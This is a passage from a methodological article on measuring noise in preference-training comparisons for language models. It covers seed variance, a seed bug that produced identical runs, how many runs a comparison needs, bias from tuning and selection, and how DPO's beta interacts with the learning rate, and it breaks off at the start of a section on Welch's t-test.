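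Results reported over several seeds don't always come from repeated training either. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports means and standard deviations over five random seeds, but those seeds control how the finished models sample their answers. The standard deviations for DPO range from 0.23 to 5.70 points across maths benchmarks and two model sizes, and they measure only the variation within single trained models.

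An effect can be statistically significant within one training run and have the opposite sign in another. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times using reinforcement learning with the same reward for accuracy, and measured one behavioural effect after each run. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant against controls from its own run.

The two kinds of error fit into one formula. Suppose a researcher trains a method $k$ times and scores every run on the same $n$ prompts. The variance of the mean score is

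$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{run}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{prompt}}^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_{\mathrm{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs on those prompts. To get $\sigma_{\mathrm{prompt}}$, one would average each prompt's score over very many runs and take the standard deviation of these averages across prompts. More runs shrink only the run part. Bouthillier and colleagues derive a general version, in which a single score has variance $V$ and any two runs have correlation $\rho$ because of whatever they share:

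$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V = \frac{(1-\rho)V}{k} + \rho V$$

The term $\rho V$ stays the same however large $k$ becomes. If the runs share only their test prompts, this term is the variance due to the choice of prompts. If they also share a data order or settings, the error from that choice remains in the mean too.

Suppose the spread between runs is 2 points and the error from the prompts is 1.4 points. The total error is then 2.4 points with one run, 1.7 with four and 1.4 with a hundred, and more runs cannot bring it below the error from the prompts. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) met this limit in a study of agents that navigate small grid worlds. With 64 test maps, the error from the choice of maps alone was larger than the target of ±5 points for one type of agent, so no number of training runs would have been enough.

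Pairing by prompt removes much of the prompt variance from a comparison of two methods, as it did for two single models. It doesn't remove the variance between training runs, because each method has its own runs. If this variance is the same for both methods, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma_{\mathrm{run}}^2/k$ plus any remaining prompt variance.

### Different seeds, identical runs

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared SFT, several preference methods and several forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, using maths problems from GSM8K's training set. Li repeated many runs with different seeds. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored 51.18% with all three seeds (42, 123 and 456). SFT and the other preference methods also produced identical scores across seeds at every size, except for one IPO run at 0.5 billion.

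Li's "new" runs were byte-for-byte identical because the code left a random seed at its default. It used PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which orders the training data and divides it between processors. The sampler uses seed 0 unless another is set, and Li's program never set one, so the data order was the same in every run. Nothing else could vary, because training started from fixed pretrained weights and the arithmetic was deterministic.

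A spread of 0.0 here means that Li counted one run three times, not that the result is perfectly precise. Some entries in Li's main results, including those for DPO and SimPO at 7 billion parameters, still show ±0.0 and should be read as single runs.

Li then corrected the code and retrained all five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in per cent. The standard deviations are recalculated from the three scores, for a reason explained below.

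| Method | Before the correction | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 | 54.36 | 0.72 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 | 52.24 | 0.27 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 | 51.15 | 2.17 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 | 49.08 | 0.75 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 | 38.67 | 2.18 |

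The correction did not change the order of the five methods, but it changed some of the gaps between them a lot. The old scores for DPO and SimPO are higher than any of their three new ones, so the data order that every earlier run shared seems to have inflated both. KTO's lead over DPO grew from 0.5 points to 2.1. A study that used only seed 123 would have found KTO a point ahead of IPO, although KTO scored lower than IPO with the other two seeds.

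Researchers can easily check for this fault by logging which examples the first few batches contain and confirming that they differ between seeds. Training losses should then separate within a few steps, and the final weights should have different checksums. A standard deviation of exactly zero, or scores that match to the last decimal place, should prompt these checks. In Li's separate sweep of 20 DPO variants, 12 had byte-identical final losses across all five seeds, so the sweep would have failed the training-loss check.

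Checking only for zero variation between runs can miss a seed that controls just part of the randomness. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed changed the random starting weights but not the data shuffling, so all three runs saw the same examples in the same order. Their results still differed, with standard deviations of up to 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper discloses that the seed didn't affect the shuffling and treats its figures as a lower bound on the full variation.

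### How large the spread is

Li reports smaller standard deviations than those in the table above, from 0.22 points for IPO to 1.78 for SimPO, because Li divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs $k$. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial on comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms, divides by $k-1$ instead. This corrects for measuring the deviations from the mean of the same few runs, which always lies closer to them than the true mean does. Dividing by $k-1$ raises the standard deviation by 41% with two runs and 22% with three, but makes little difference with many.

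Li had only two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters, which scored 16.45% and 12.43%. Their standard deviation is 2.01 points by Li's method, or 2.84 if the divisor is $k-1$. Li suggests that training may be less stable at this size, but two runs are very weak evidence for that. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.3 to 91 points. The intervals for IPO and SimPO, which had three runs each, are also wide. IPO's extends up to 1.7 points and SimPO's starts at 1.1, so the data don't firmly establish that IPO is steadier than SimPO.

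Other studies that repeated preference training found spreads at the lower end of this range. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the standard deviation over three runs was 0.3 to 0.5 points for both ordinary DPO and the new method. The new method led by 3.9 to 4.6 points, a gap that is easy to distinguish from run noise. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used five seeds to train Qwen3 4B to describe a model's internal activations in words. DPO raised the main score over SFT by an average of 0.089, and the standard deviation of that gain was 0.010. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five training sequences on three models, and its results suggest that DPO generally makes a model less sensitive to the seed.

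The spread between runs depends on the method, the starting model and the test, so a figure from one paper isn't safe to use in another. In *PRIOR* (2026), scores from the same reinforcement-learning recipe had a standard deviation of 0.19 points when training started from one SFT model and 1.08 when it started from another. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on standard language-understanding tasks with five seeds, and its variances correspond to standard deviations of about 0.3 points on one task and 4.3 on another. Tasks with less variation tended to have more data, which agrees with the finding in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) that seeds matter most on small datasets.

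An overall score can also hide variation in its parts. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sequences of physical events, includes two runs each of SimPO and KTO on Qwen3.5 9B. Both SimPO runs scored 57.2% overall, but 57.0% and 55.0% on questions with four events. The two KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, and 35.0% and 41.5% on the four-event questions. A researcher who trained KTO once could have reported either four-event score by luck, a difference of 6.5 points.

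Supervised fine-tuning can also vary a great deal from run to run. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained several open models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks interpreting differences between datasets and training recipes, and built five more datasets to improve the scores. They then trained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, which set the adapter's starting weights and the data order. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions.

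They report a sampling error of ±3.4 points for their 1,000-question test and describe the training variation as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, as is usual, the standard error is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation between runs is 4.4 points, about two and a half times the standard error. With three runs, the 95% interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the ratio is very imprecise, but even the lower end is larger than the standard error.

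These three scores don't look like draws from a bell curve, since two nearly coincide and one is far below. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think the recipe may occasionally fail, rather than produce smoothly varying results. In the low run, the model left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. Format may also explain the unstable DPO results at 3 billion parameters in Li's study, where the untrained model scored 62.9% under a lenient reading of its answers and 10.7% under a strict one. When one run scores far from the rest, researchers should check whether the model has lost an ability or only changed how it presents its answers.

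Other properties varied little between the Greek runs. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. A recipe can therefore change behaviour repeatably even when its accuracy varies too much between runs to support comparisons.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The variance of a difference between two methods leads directly to the number of runs. Ignore the prompt part for now, and suppose each method has $k$ runs with the same spread $\sigma$. The standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference $\delta$ must be 2.8 standard errors, as in the calculation for judges. Solving for $k$ gives

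$$k = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times \sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The table gives the number of runs for each method, rounded up.

| Spread between runs | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 point | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 points | 63 | 16 | 3 |
| 4.4 points | 304 | 76 | 13 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed, and so does doubling the spread. The formula assumes the spread is known, but researchers must estimate it from the same few runs. Correcting for this adds about one run per method, so 6 becomes 7 and 63 becomes 64. The correction is larger for the smallest entries, and a single run gives no estimate of the spread. If the two methods have different spreads, $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$ replaces $2\sigma^2$. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked for a 90% chance of detection,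 which raises the constant from 15.7 to about 21. They would have needed 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, and their budget allowed neither.

The number of runs needed to support a claim depends partly on the size of the difference being measured. *QLPO* (2026) compares two reinforcement-learning methods on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with three runs each. The new method scored 69.0% and the old one 68.7%, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5 points. Detecting a true difference of 0.3 points would take about 36 runs per method. The new method also shortened the answers by 27%, and by the same formula, three runs are about enough to detect a change that large. The paper accordingly claims shorter answers and treats the difference in accuracy as noise.

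Small samples can mislead even when researchers run a significance test. In 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* split ten runs of one algorithm, identical except for their seeds, into two groups of five. A test found the groups significantly different (p = 0.0016). Colas and colleagues point out that the usual tests assume roughly bell-shaped results, and five runs are too few to check that. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning on small budgets, Verma (2026) reviewed his earlier findings and retracted one that rested on a single seed.

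Reusing each seed for both methods may reduce the number of runs needed. If a particular data order helps or harms both methods equally, its effect cancels in the difference. But in Li's corrected results, SimPO had its best score with seed 456, while DPO, IPO and KTO had their worst. Three seeds are too few to show whether that pattern is real, but pairing may not help. Researchers can calculate the difference between methods for each seed and use the spread of those differences to estimate the noise.

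The runs should also vary everything the claim is meant to cover. If a developer will redo SFT before applying DPO, repeating only the DPO stage leaves out part of the variation they will see. *StudentSim* (2026), which trains models to imitate students, retrained both stages from scratch for each repeat, with new seeds for the trainer and the data sampler. Bouthillier and colleagues found that when they varied only the starting weights, even a hundred runs estimated a method's average performance no better than about two fully independent repeats, each with its own search for settings. Varying every source except the search gave much better estimates on most tasks and took no extra computation.

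Whether researchers can afford enough runs depends mostly on model size. Li's DPO runs took about 20 minutes on one H100 processor at 1.5 billion parameters and six hours at 7 billion. Detecting a one-point difference between two methods when the spread between runs is 2 points takes 126 runs in total, or 42 processor-hours for the smaller model and 756 for the larger. At Li's price of $3 an hour, that is about $130 for the smaller model and $2,300 for the larger, excluding evaluation.

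## How tuning can create an apparent gain

Repeated runs show how much a score varies under one configuration (one choice of learning rate, β and other training settings). But researchers usually try several configurations and report the best. Tuning noise is the part of a difference in score that comes from which configurations they tried and how they picked the best one, rather than from the method.

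Tuning can favour a new method in three ways. Its developers may search more configurations for it than for the baseline. They may choose its configuration by its score on the same benchmark they report. Or they may run the baseline with settings that worked for another model or dataset but work badly for the one being tested.

### The best of many equal runs

Suppose two methods are equally good and their settings make no difference, so that every run's score is a draw from the same bell curve. The best of $n$ scores lies below a value $v$ only if all $n$ scores do. If $F(v)$ is the chance that a single score lies below $v$, the chance for the best one is $F(v)^n$, and its expected value is

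$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \int v \, dF(v)^n$$

For a bell curve, this equals the mean plus $m_n$ standard deviations, where $m_n$ grows with the number of tries:

| Configurations tried | $m_n$ | Expected lead over one average run, if the spread is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 3.0 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

A researcher who tries three values for each of three settings of a new method tests 27 configurations. If the baseline gets only five, the new method's best score will be about 1.7 points higher on average, even if the two methods are equally good. If the baseline gets a single run, the expected lead is 4 points. Only variation between runs contributes to this lead. A benchmark whose prompts happen to be hard for every model lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't widen the gap.

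Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, say that papers often compare the best variant of a new method, found by a grid search, with a baseline at fixed default settings. The problem is older than preference optimisation. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) attributes part of the language model RoBERTa's improvement over its predecessor, BERT, to a larger tuning budget.

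### Performance as a function of the search budget

In a real search, some configurations are better than others, so part of the gain from a larger search is genuine. Comparing two methods is still unfair if one had a larger search. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposed that researchers report the expected best score on validation data (examples set aside for choosing settings) for each number of configurations, from one up to the number they tried. If they drew the configurations at random, they can estimate all these scores from the runs they already have.

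For example, suppose three random configurations scored 50, 52 and 57. A researcher with a budget of two would draw one of three pairs, with best scores of 52, 57 and 57, so the expected best is 55.3. The original estimator gives 54.6, which is slightly too low, because it in effect draws with replacement and so can count the same run twice. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) introduced an unbiased version that corrects this. The difference matters most when the budget is close to the number of runs.

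The curves for two methods can cross. Suppose method A's configurations average 50 points with a standard deviation of 1, and method B's average 48 with a standard deviation of 3. With up to three configurations each, A has the higher expected best score. With four or more, B does, and with 27 it leads by 54 to 52. Two studies with different budgets could therefore rank A and B in opposite orders, even if both were reported honestly. *Show Your Work* found the same effect with model sizes, where a small budget could favour a smaller model and a large budget a bigger one.

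### Choosing and reporting on the same benchmark

Some of the best configuration's score is luck, because researchers chose it for being high. Let the true scores of the configurations have standard deviation $\sigma_{\mathrm{true}}$, and let the errors from seeds and prompts have standard deviation $\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}$. If both follow bell curves, the winner's reported score overstates its true score by an average of

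$$m_n\,\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\mathrm{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2}}$$

With 27 configurations and both standard deviations at 2 points, the winner would appear to be 5.7 points better than the average configuration. On average, half of that lead would be noise and would disappear if someone retrained the winner with a new seed and scored it on new prompts.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied this effect in older kinds of machine learning. They argued that a criterion for choosing between models needs low variance at least as much as it needs to be unbiased. A noisy criterion lets the search overfit, just as a model can overfit its training data. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so it is a risky basis for choosing among many configurations.

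Testing on new prompts and retraining with new seeds remove different kinds of luck. If researchers choose a model using one set of prompts and report its score on another, the score no longer includes luck from the first set. But a model from a lucky training run really is better than models from other runs of the same method, so it will do well on the new prompts too. Only retraining shows whether the method can produce such a model again. Because the AlphaPO and SimPO scores in the previous section come from the best runs, they are probably higher than a new run would reach.

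Trying the same number of settings for each method doesn't always cancel this bias. Suppose one method's scores vary by half a point between runs and another's by 2 points, and settings again make no difference. After 27 tries each, the best reported score is about 1 point too high for the first method and 4 points too high for the second.

### How much the settings matter in DPO

The size of the problem depends on how much scores change with the settings. Mahadik and colleagues measured this for DPO in the Qwen3 experiments that also compared two judges. They gave each of the five models the same SFT, then trained it on 258,622 preference pairs from the public Dolci-Instruct-DPO dataset. The nine shared configurations combined learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6 with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Additional configurations covered the range where good learning rates seemed to lie.

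At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst configurations differed by about 295 Elo points, which gives the best an 84.5% chance of winning a comparison with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, which corresponds to a 73.3% chance of winning. The worst configurations scored below the SFT model, so a researcher who chose one of them could have concluded that DPO makes this model worse.

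The 295-point range across the grid of 16 configurations is unlikely to be due to chance. If all 16 models were equally good, the range would average 295 points only if each rating had a standard error of about 84 points. With 500 prompts per opponent, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 16 points near an even match. Mahadik and colleagues trained each configuration with only one seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. To make up the difference, it would have to be equivalent to about 12 percentage points of win rate, far more than in any of the repeated preference-training experiments described earlier.

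The 176-point gain appears from context to be for the best configuration, so selection probably inflates it a little. If variation between runs adds an error equivalent to 4 points of win rate, or about 28 Elo points, then by the formula above, picking the best of 16 configurations would overstate its rating by about 22 points. Most of the gain would remain, but a 20-point lead over this DPO model would be weak evidence that a rival method was better.

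The best configuration also depended on the test. The next table shows the best of all the configurations for each test and model size, with the learning rate in millionths followed by β. To combine benchmarks, Mahadik and colleagues converted each benchmark's scores to standard deviations from its mean across configurations, then averaged the converted scores.

| Qwen3 size | Configurations | Best on chat benchmarks | Best on static benchmarks | Best on all eleven |
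|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10 | 8, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 4, 0.01 |
| 1.7B | 10 | 4, 0.02 | 8, 0.01 | 8, 0.01 |
| 4B | 18 | 0.4, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 |
| 8B | 15 | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 1, 0.01 |
| 14B | 17 | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.02 | 0.4, 0.01 |

At 8B, the best learning rate for static benchmarks was ten times the best one for chat. If researchers tune a new method for AlpacaEval but take the baseline's settings from a paper that tuned for maths and knowledge tests, the baseline will probably do badly on AlpacaEval for that reason alone. Many of the best settings were also at the edge of the tested range. For example, 0.01 was the lowest β in any of these grids, so a lower value might have been better.

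Which configuration wins is less certain than the overall spread. When Mahadik and colleagues resampled the eleven benchmarks with replacement, the original winner among the nine shared configurations came first again in 48% to 71% of the resamples, depending on model size. This tests only the choice of benchmarks, and a new training seed could also change the winner.

### Validation loss as a guide

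Running several benchmarks for every configuration is expensive, so it would be convenient to choose by validation loss, the DPO loss on preference pairs held out from training. Mahadik and colleagues tested this with 1,300 such pairs. They measured the cost of a bad choice as regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{chosen score}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

Regret is 0 for the best configuration and 1 for the worst. Choosing the configuration with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret across the five sizes of 0.62 on chat benchmarks, 0.50 on static ones and 0.53 on all eleven. If scores were spread evenly between the best and the worst, a random choice would have an average regret of 0.5. At 0.6B, the configuration with the lowest loss scored worst on the chat benchmarks.

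Validation loss did better as a selection criterion in an earlier set of experiments by the same team. These used a search algorithm to minimise the loss directly, with 20 trials per model size over a much wider range of settings. The chosen configurations had an average regret of 0.16 on static benchmarks but 0.39 on chat, and at 1.7B the chosen configuration ranked 16th of 18 for chat. The wider range probably included some very bad configurations that almost any criterion would avoid, which makes a low regret easier to achieve.

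### Why β and the learning rate can't be tuned separately

Part of the trouble with validation loss comes from the DPO formula. The loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta = h_w - h_l$ is the margin, the amount by which training has moved the model towards the better answer and away from the worse one. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β has two effects in this expression. Differentiating with respect to the margin gives

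$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The β inside $\sigma$ sets how large the margin must become before the pair stops contributing much to training, as described in the first section. The β in front multiplies every update. At the start, when $\Delta = 0$, the gradient is $-\beta/2$, so cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the first step ten times smaller. With plain gradient descent, dividing the learning rate by ten would do the same.

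A small β should let the model drift further from the reference, but it also slows the drift. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that training effectively stops once the gradient falls below some small threshold $\tau$. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau$ and solving for the margin gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

If β is at most $2\tau$, the gradient starts below the threshold and the model hardly moves. As β increases beyond $2\tau$, the final margin rises to a peak at about $4.6\tau$ and then falls. Experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and plain gradient descent showed roughly the same pattern. The KL divergence from the reference reached 0.83 per token with β at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01, and it barely changed at the smallest values of β.

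The loss depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$, so it can't rank runs that have different values of β. A run with half the β and twice the margin has the same loss. Kruzhilov trained one model on UltraFeedback with β at 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and another with β doubled and the learning rate halved. Their validation losses were almost identical, but one drifted about three times as far from the reference, and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. Many published gains of one preference method over another are much smaller than that.

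Most developers use AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. AdamW divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor such as β largely cancels out. Kruzhilov found that the slowdown returns under AdamW when β is very small. All the experiments trained low-rank adapters on models of up to 4 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in full fine-tuning is unknown. The problem with comparing losses follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on the optimiser.

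Mahadik and colleagues used AdamW and compared learning rates separately for each β, which removes the problem of scale. The correlation between low loss and high benchmark scores still ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B. These correlations are very rough because each β had only a few learning rates, but they suggest that the entanglement isn't the only reason validation loss is a poor guide.

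To fix this, Kruzhilov divides the loss by β and subtracts a constant. This leaves the best possible model unchanged but removes the extra factor from the gradient, so β and the learning rate control separate things. The change isn't meant to outperform well-tuned DPO, and scores did not differ significantly across eight pairs of runs.

The same factor appears in SimPO and KTO, so giving every method the same learning rate isn't neutral. Values of β aren't comparable between methods either. Because SimPO normalises by length, a β of 2 in SimPO has the same weight on a 200-token answer as a β of 0.01 in DPO.

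### Settings carried over from another model or dataset

Because tuning a large model takes a lot of compute, researchers often reuse settings that worked on a smaller one. Mahadik and colleagues tested how well settings transfer, using the nine configurations that all five model sizes shared. On the chat benchmarks, the rankings at 0.6B and 1.7B correlated at 0.70, and those at 4B, 8B and 14B correlated with each other at 0.48 to 0.82. But settings that ranked well on the two smaller models tended to rank poorly on the three larger ones, with all six correlations between the groups negative, from −0.13 to −0.72.

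A learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β at 0.01 was the best of the nine configurations at both 0.6B and 1.7B, judged on all eleven benchmarks. At 4B it was practically the worst, with a regret of 0.997. At 8B its regret was only 0.287, so the harm from reusing it at a larger size didn't simply grow with the difference in size.

The result at 4B is unlikely to be due to one unlucky run, because the same learning rate with β at 0.04 also did badly, with a regret of 0.92. A learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ was apparently too high for this model. At 8B, the same learning rate was tolerable with β at 0.01 but gave the worst result of the nine configurations with β at 0.04. This may be a real interaction between the two settings or the effect of a single bad seed, and one run per configuration isn't enough to tell which.

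The negative correlations are also less certain than they look. With nine configurations, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.93, and only the strongest of the six, −0.72, is distinguishable from zero on its own. The six results also aren't independent, since they all compare the same two small models with the same three larger ones. On all eleven benchmarks, the correlations between the groups were negative again, but the larger models agreed much less with each other, with a correlation of −0.02 between 8B and 14B. There is good evidence that reusing settings can go badly wrong, but much weaker evidence for a systematic reversal somewhere between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

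The published regrets are also inconsistent. Mahadik and colleagues list the same winner among the nine configurations for 8B and 14B, so using either size's winner at 4B should give the same regret, but they report 0.03 for the 8B winner and 0.25 for the 14B winner. Perhaps they standardised the scores over different sets of configurations, which would be another reason not to read much into small differences in regret.

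Reusing settings across model families was no safer. The rankings of the same nine configurations on Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B had a correlation of 0.67, but the correlation was −0.67 between Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and −0.40 between Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. None of these correlations is clearly different from zero, but a researcher who wants to reuse settings would need a strong positive one, and two of the three are negative.

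Changing the preference data had a large effect too. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine configurations with UltraFeedback and compared the winning configurations on all eleven benchmarks. Each configuration below is again written as the learning rate in millionths followed by β.

| Qwen3 size | Best with Dolci | Best with UltraFeedback | Regret of Dolci settings on UltraFeedback | Regret of UltraFeedback settings on Dolci |
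|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best settings for each dataset were the worst of the nine for the other. The main reason may be the number of training steps rather than the content of the data. UltraFeedback has 60,000 training pairs, so one pass through it took about 469 steps, compared with 2,031 for Dolci. A run with less than a quarter of the steps may need a learning rate about four times as high to change the model as much, and the best learning rates for the two datasets differed by a factor of four at both 8B and 14B. The experiment can't separate this explanation from a difference in the preferences themselves. Either way, a researcher who copies settings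 from another paper risks using ones that work badly on a different dataset.

Regret also doesn't measure how many benchmark points a bad choice loses. If all nine configurations score within a point of each other, the worst still has a regret of 1. This matters most at 0.6B, where the static scores varied much less than the chat scores.

### Two studies with wide searches

Ahrabian and colleagues tried to find out both what a typical user could expect from a method and what it could achieve at its best. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on a dataset about safety and helpfulness and tested it on prompts from another dataset. They compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer. A reward model scored the answers. The whole study took roughly 86,000 GPU-hours.

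At their best settings, DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO performed similarly. DPO's average reward was 1.6, and the other two were within 0.05 of it. DPO's best model beat SimPO's on 47.5% of prompts. When the comparison used the model at each method's 75th percentile, meaning one that outscored three quarters of that method's configurations, DPO's win rate fell to 44.3%. Many DPO configurations did not improve on the SFT model, while SimPO and LN-DPO had better average results across their grids. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore recommend SimPO as a starting point, mainly because it depends less on finding the right settings.

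The choice of settings weakens this conclusion. The study tried 24 combinations of SimPO's own settings and five of DPO's, each with the same choices of learning rate and number of passes through the data. SimPO's best model therefore came from nearly five times as many attempts, which could account for some of its small lead over DPO's best. The typical results also depend on which settings were tried. DPO's β values ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, and lower values generally did better, so leaving out the higher ones would have raised DPO's average. The study also dates from 2024 and covers only one model. It is good evidence that two methods with similar best results can have different typical results, but not that SimPO is generally less sensitive to its settings.

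Spangher and colleagues gave every algorithm the same tuning budget of 27 configurations. After consulting each algorithm's developers, they chose three settings to tune and tried three values of each. For every algorithm, two of these settings were the learning rate and the weight of the penalty for drifting from the SFT model. They repeated the search on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts with a learned reward, summarising them with a rule-based reward, and answering prompts helpfully and harmlessly. They picked the best runs by reward and by word overlap with reference answers. Because they did not use the win rate against the SFT model to pick runs, selection inflates it less than it inflates the reward.

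They name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and Best-of-N as the consistent leaders. REINFORCE and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning, and Best-of-N trains a model to imitate the best of several of its own answers. With the larger judge, DPO and IPO each beat the SFT model on 69% of summarisation prompts. On the helpfulness task, DPO again reached 69% but IPO reached only 51%, so "consistent" overstates IPO's results.

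Testing the same number of configurations for each algorithm also didn't guarantee them an equal chance of finding a good one. Most algorithms did best at a learning rate of 1e-7, the lowest in the stated grid, so some might have improved at a lower one. Running 17 algorithms with 27 configurations on three tasks would take about 1,400 runs, but Spangher and colleagues report more than 3,500 and don't explain the difference. If some algorithms got more of the additional runs than others, the tuning budget wasn't equal.

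This study also used an unusual version of DPO. It collected new preferences during training, and its best β on both summarisation tasks was 0. In the standard DPO loss, a β of 0 makes the loss constant, so the model would learn nothing. β must have had another role in this implementation, so the study's advice on settings shouldn't be applied to ordinary DPO.

### Default settings or separate tuning

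Two common ideas of a fair comparison are to run every method with its default settings and to tune each method separately, but these answer different questions.

Comparing methods at their default settings shows what users would get without any tuning of their own, and it prevents researchers from tuning their favourite method more than the others. But defaults are themselves the result of tuning. If the developers of a new method choose its defaults on the model and benchmark they report, while the baseline's defaults date from an older model, the comparison is still between a tuned method and an untuned one. The results of Mahadik and colleagues suggest that this could make the baseline look worse than no preference training at all. SimPO's low scores in Li's study may also reflect its settings as much as its loss.

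Tuning each loss separately is the better standard for claiming that one loss beats another, because a bad choice of settings is less likely to decide the result. It requires a rule for what counts as an equal search, and no rule is perfect. DPO has two main settings and SimPO has three, so trying 27 configurations of each covers DPO's range of settings more densely. SimPO's runs use less compute because they need no reference model, so equal computing time would allow more of them. Reporting the expected best score for each search budget shows how these choices affect the comparison, and readers can look up the scores for their own budget.

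To compare the methods carefully, researchers would tune both equally, extend the search range whenever the best setting lies at its edge, and choose configurations using prompts that are not in the final test. They would then retrain the chosen configurations with new seeds and report only those runs, excluding the original winning runs from the average because luck helped select them.

The search does not need to train every configuration to completion. Mahadik and colleagues found that after 600 of about 2,031 steps, the rankings of configurations on all eleven benchmarks already correlated with the final ones at 0.63 to 0.90. At 4B, choosing the best configuration at that point would have picked the eventual winner. Some of this agreement is shared luck, because the early and final scores come from the same training run, but retraining the finalists corrects for this.

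Tuning is still expensive. Each DPO configuration at 4B took about 99 hours on an H100. Trying 27 configurations for each of two methods would take about 5,400 hours, or $16,000 at Li's price of $3 an hour. Stopping the search runs 30% of the way through and then training each method's best configuration five times in full would take about 2,600 hours, or $7,800, excluding evaluation.

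## Significance, power and many comparisons

Even with several runs of each well-tuned method, researchers need a rule for deciding whether the difference between two averages is more than noise. They usually use a significance test, which starts by assuming that both methods have the same true average (the null hypothesis). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if that assumption is true. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

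A p-value of 0.03 means that equally good methods would produce a difference at least this large in 3% of experiments. It doesn't mean that there is a 3% chance the methods are equally good. Some comparisons of equally good methods will therefore give significant results, which are false positives. In a tutorial example, Colas and colleagues compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms with five runs each and got a p-value of 0.031, although the algorithms' true performance was the same.

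### Welch's t-test

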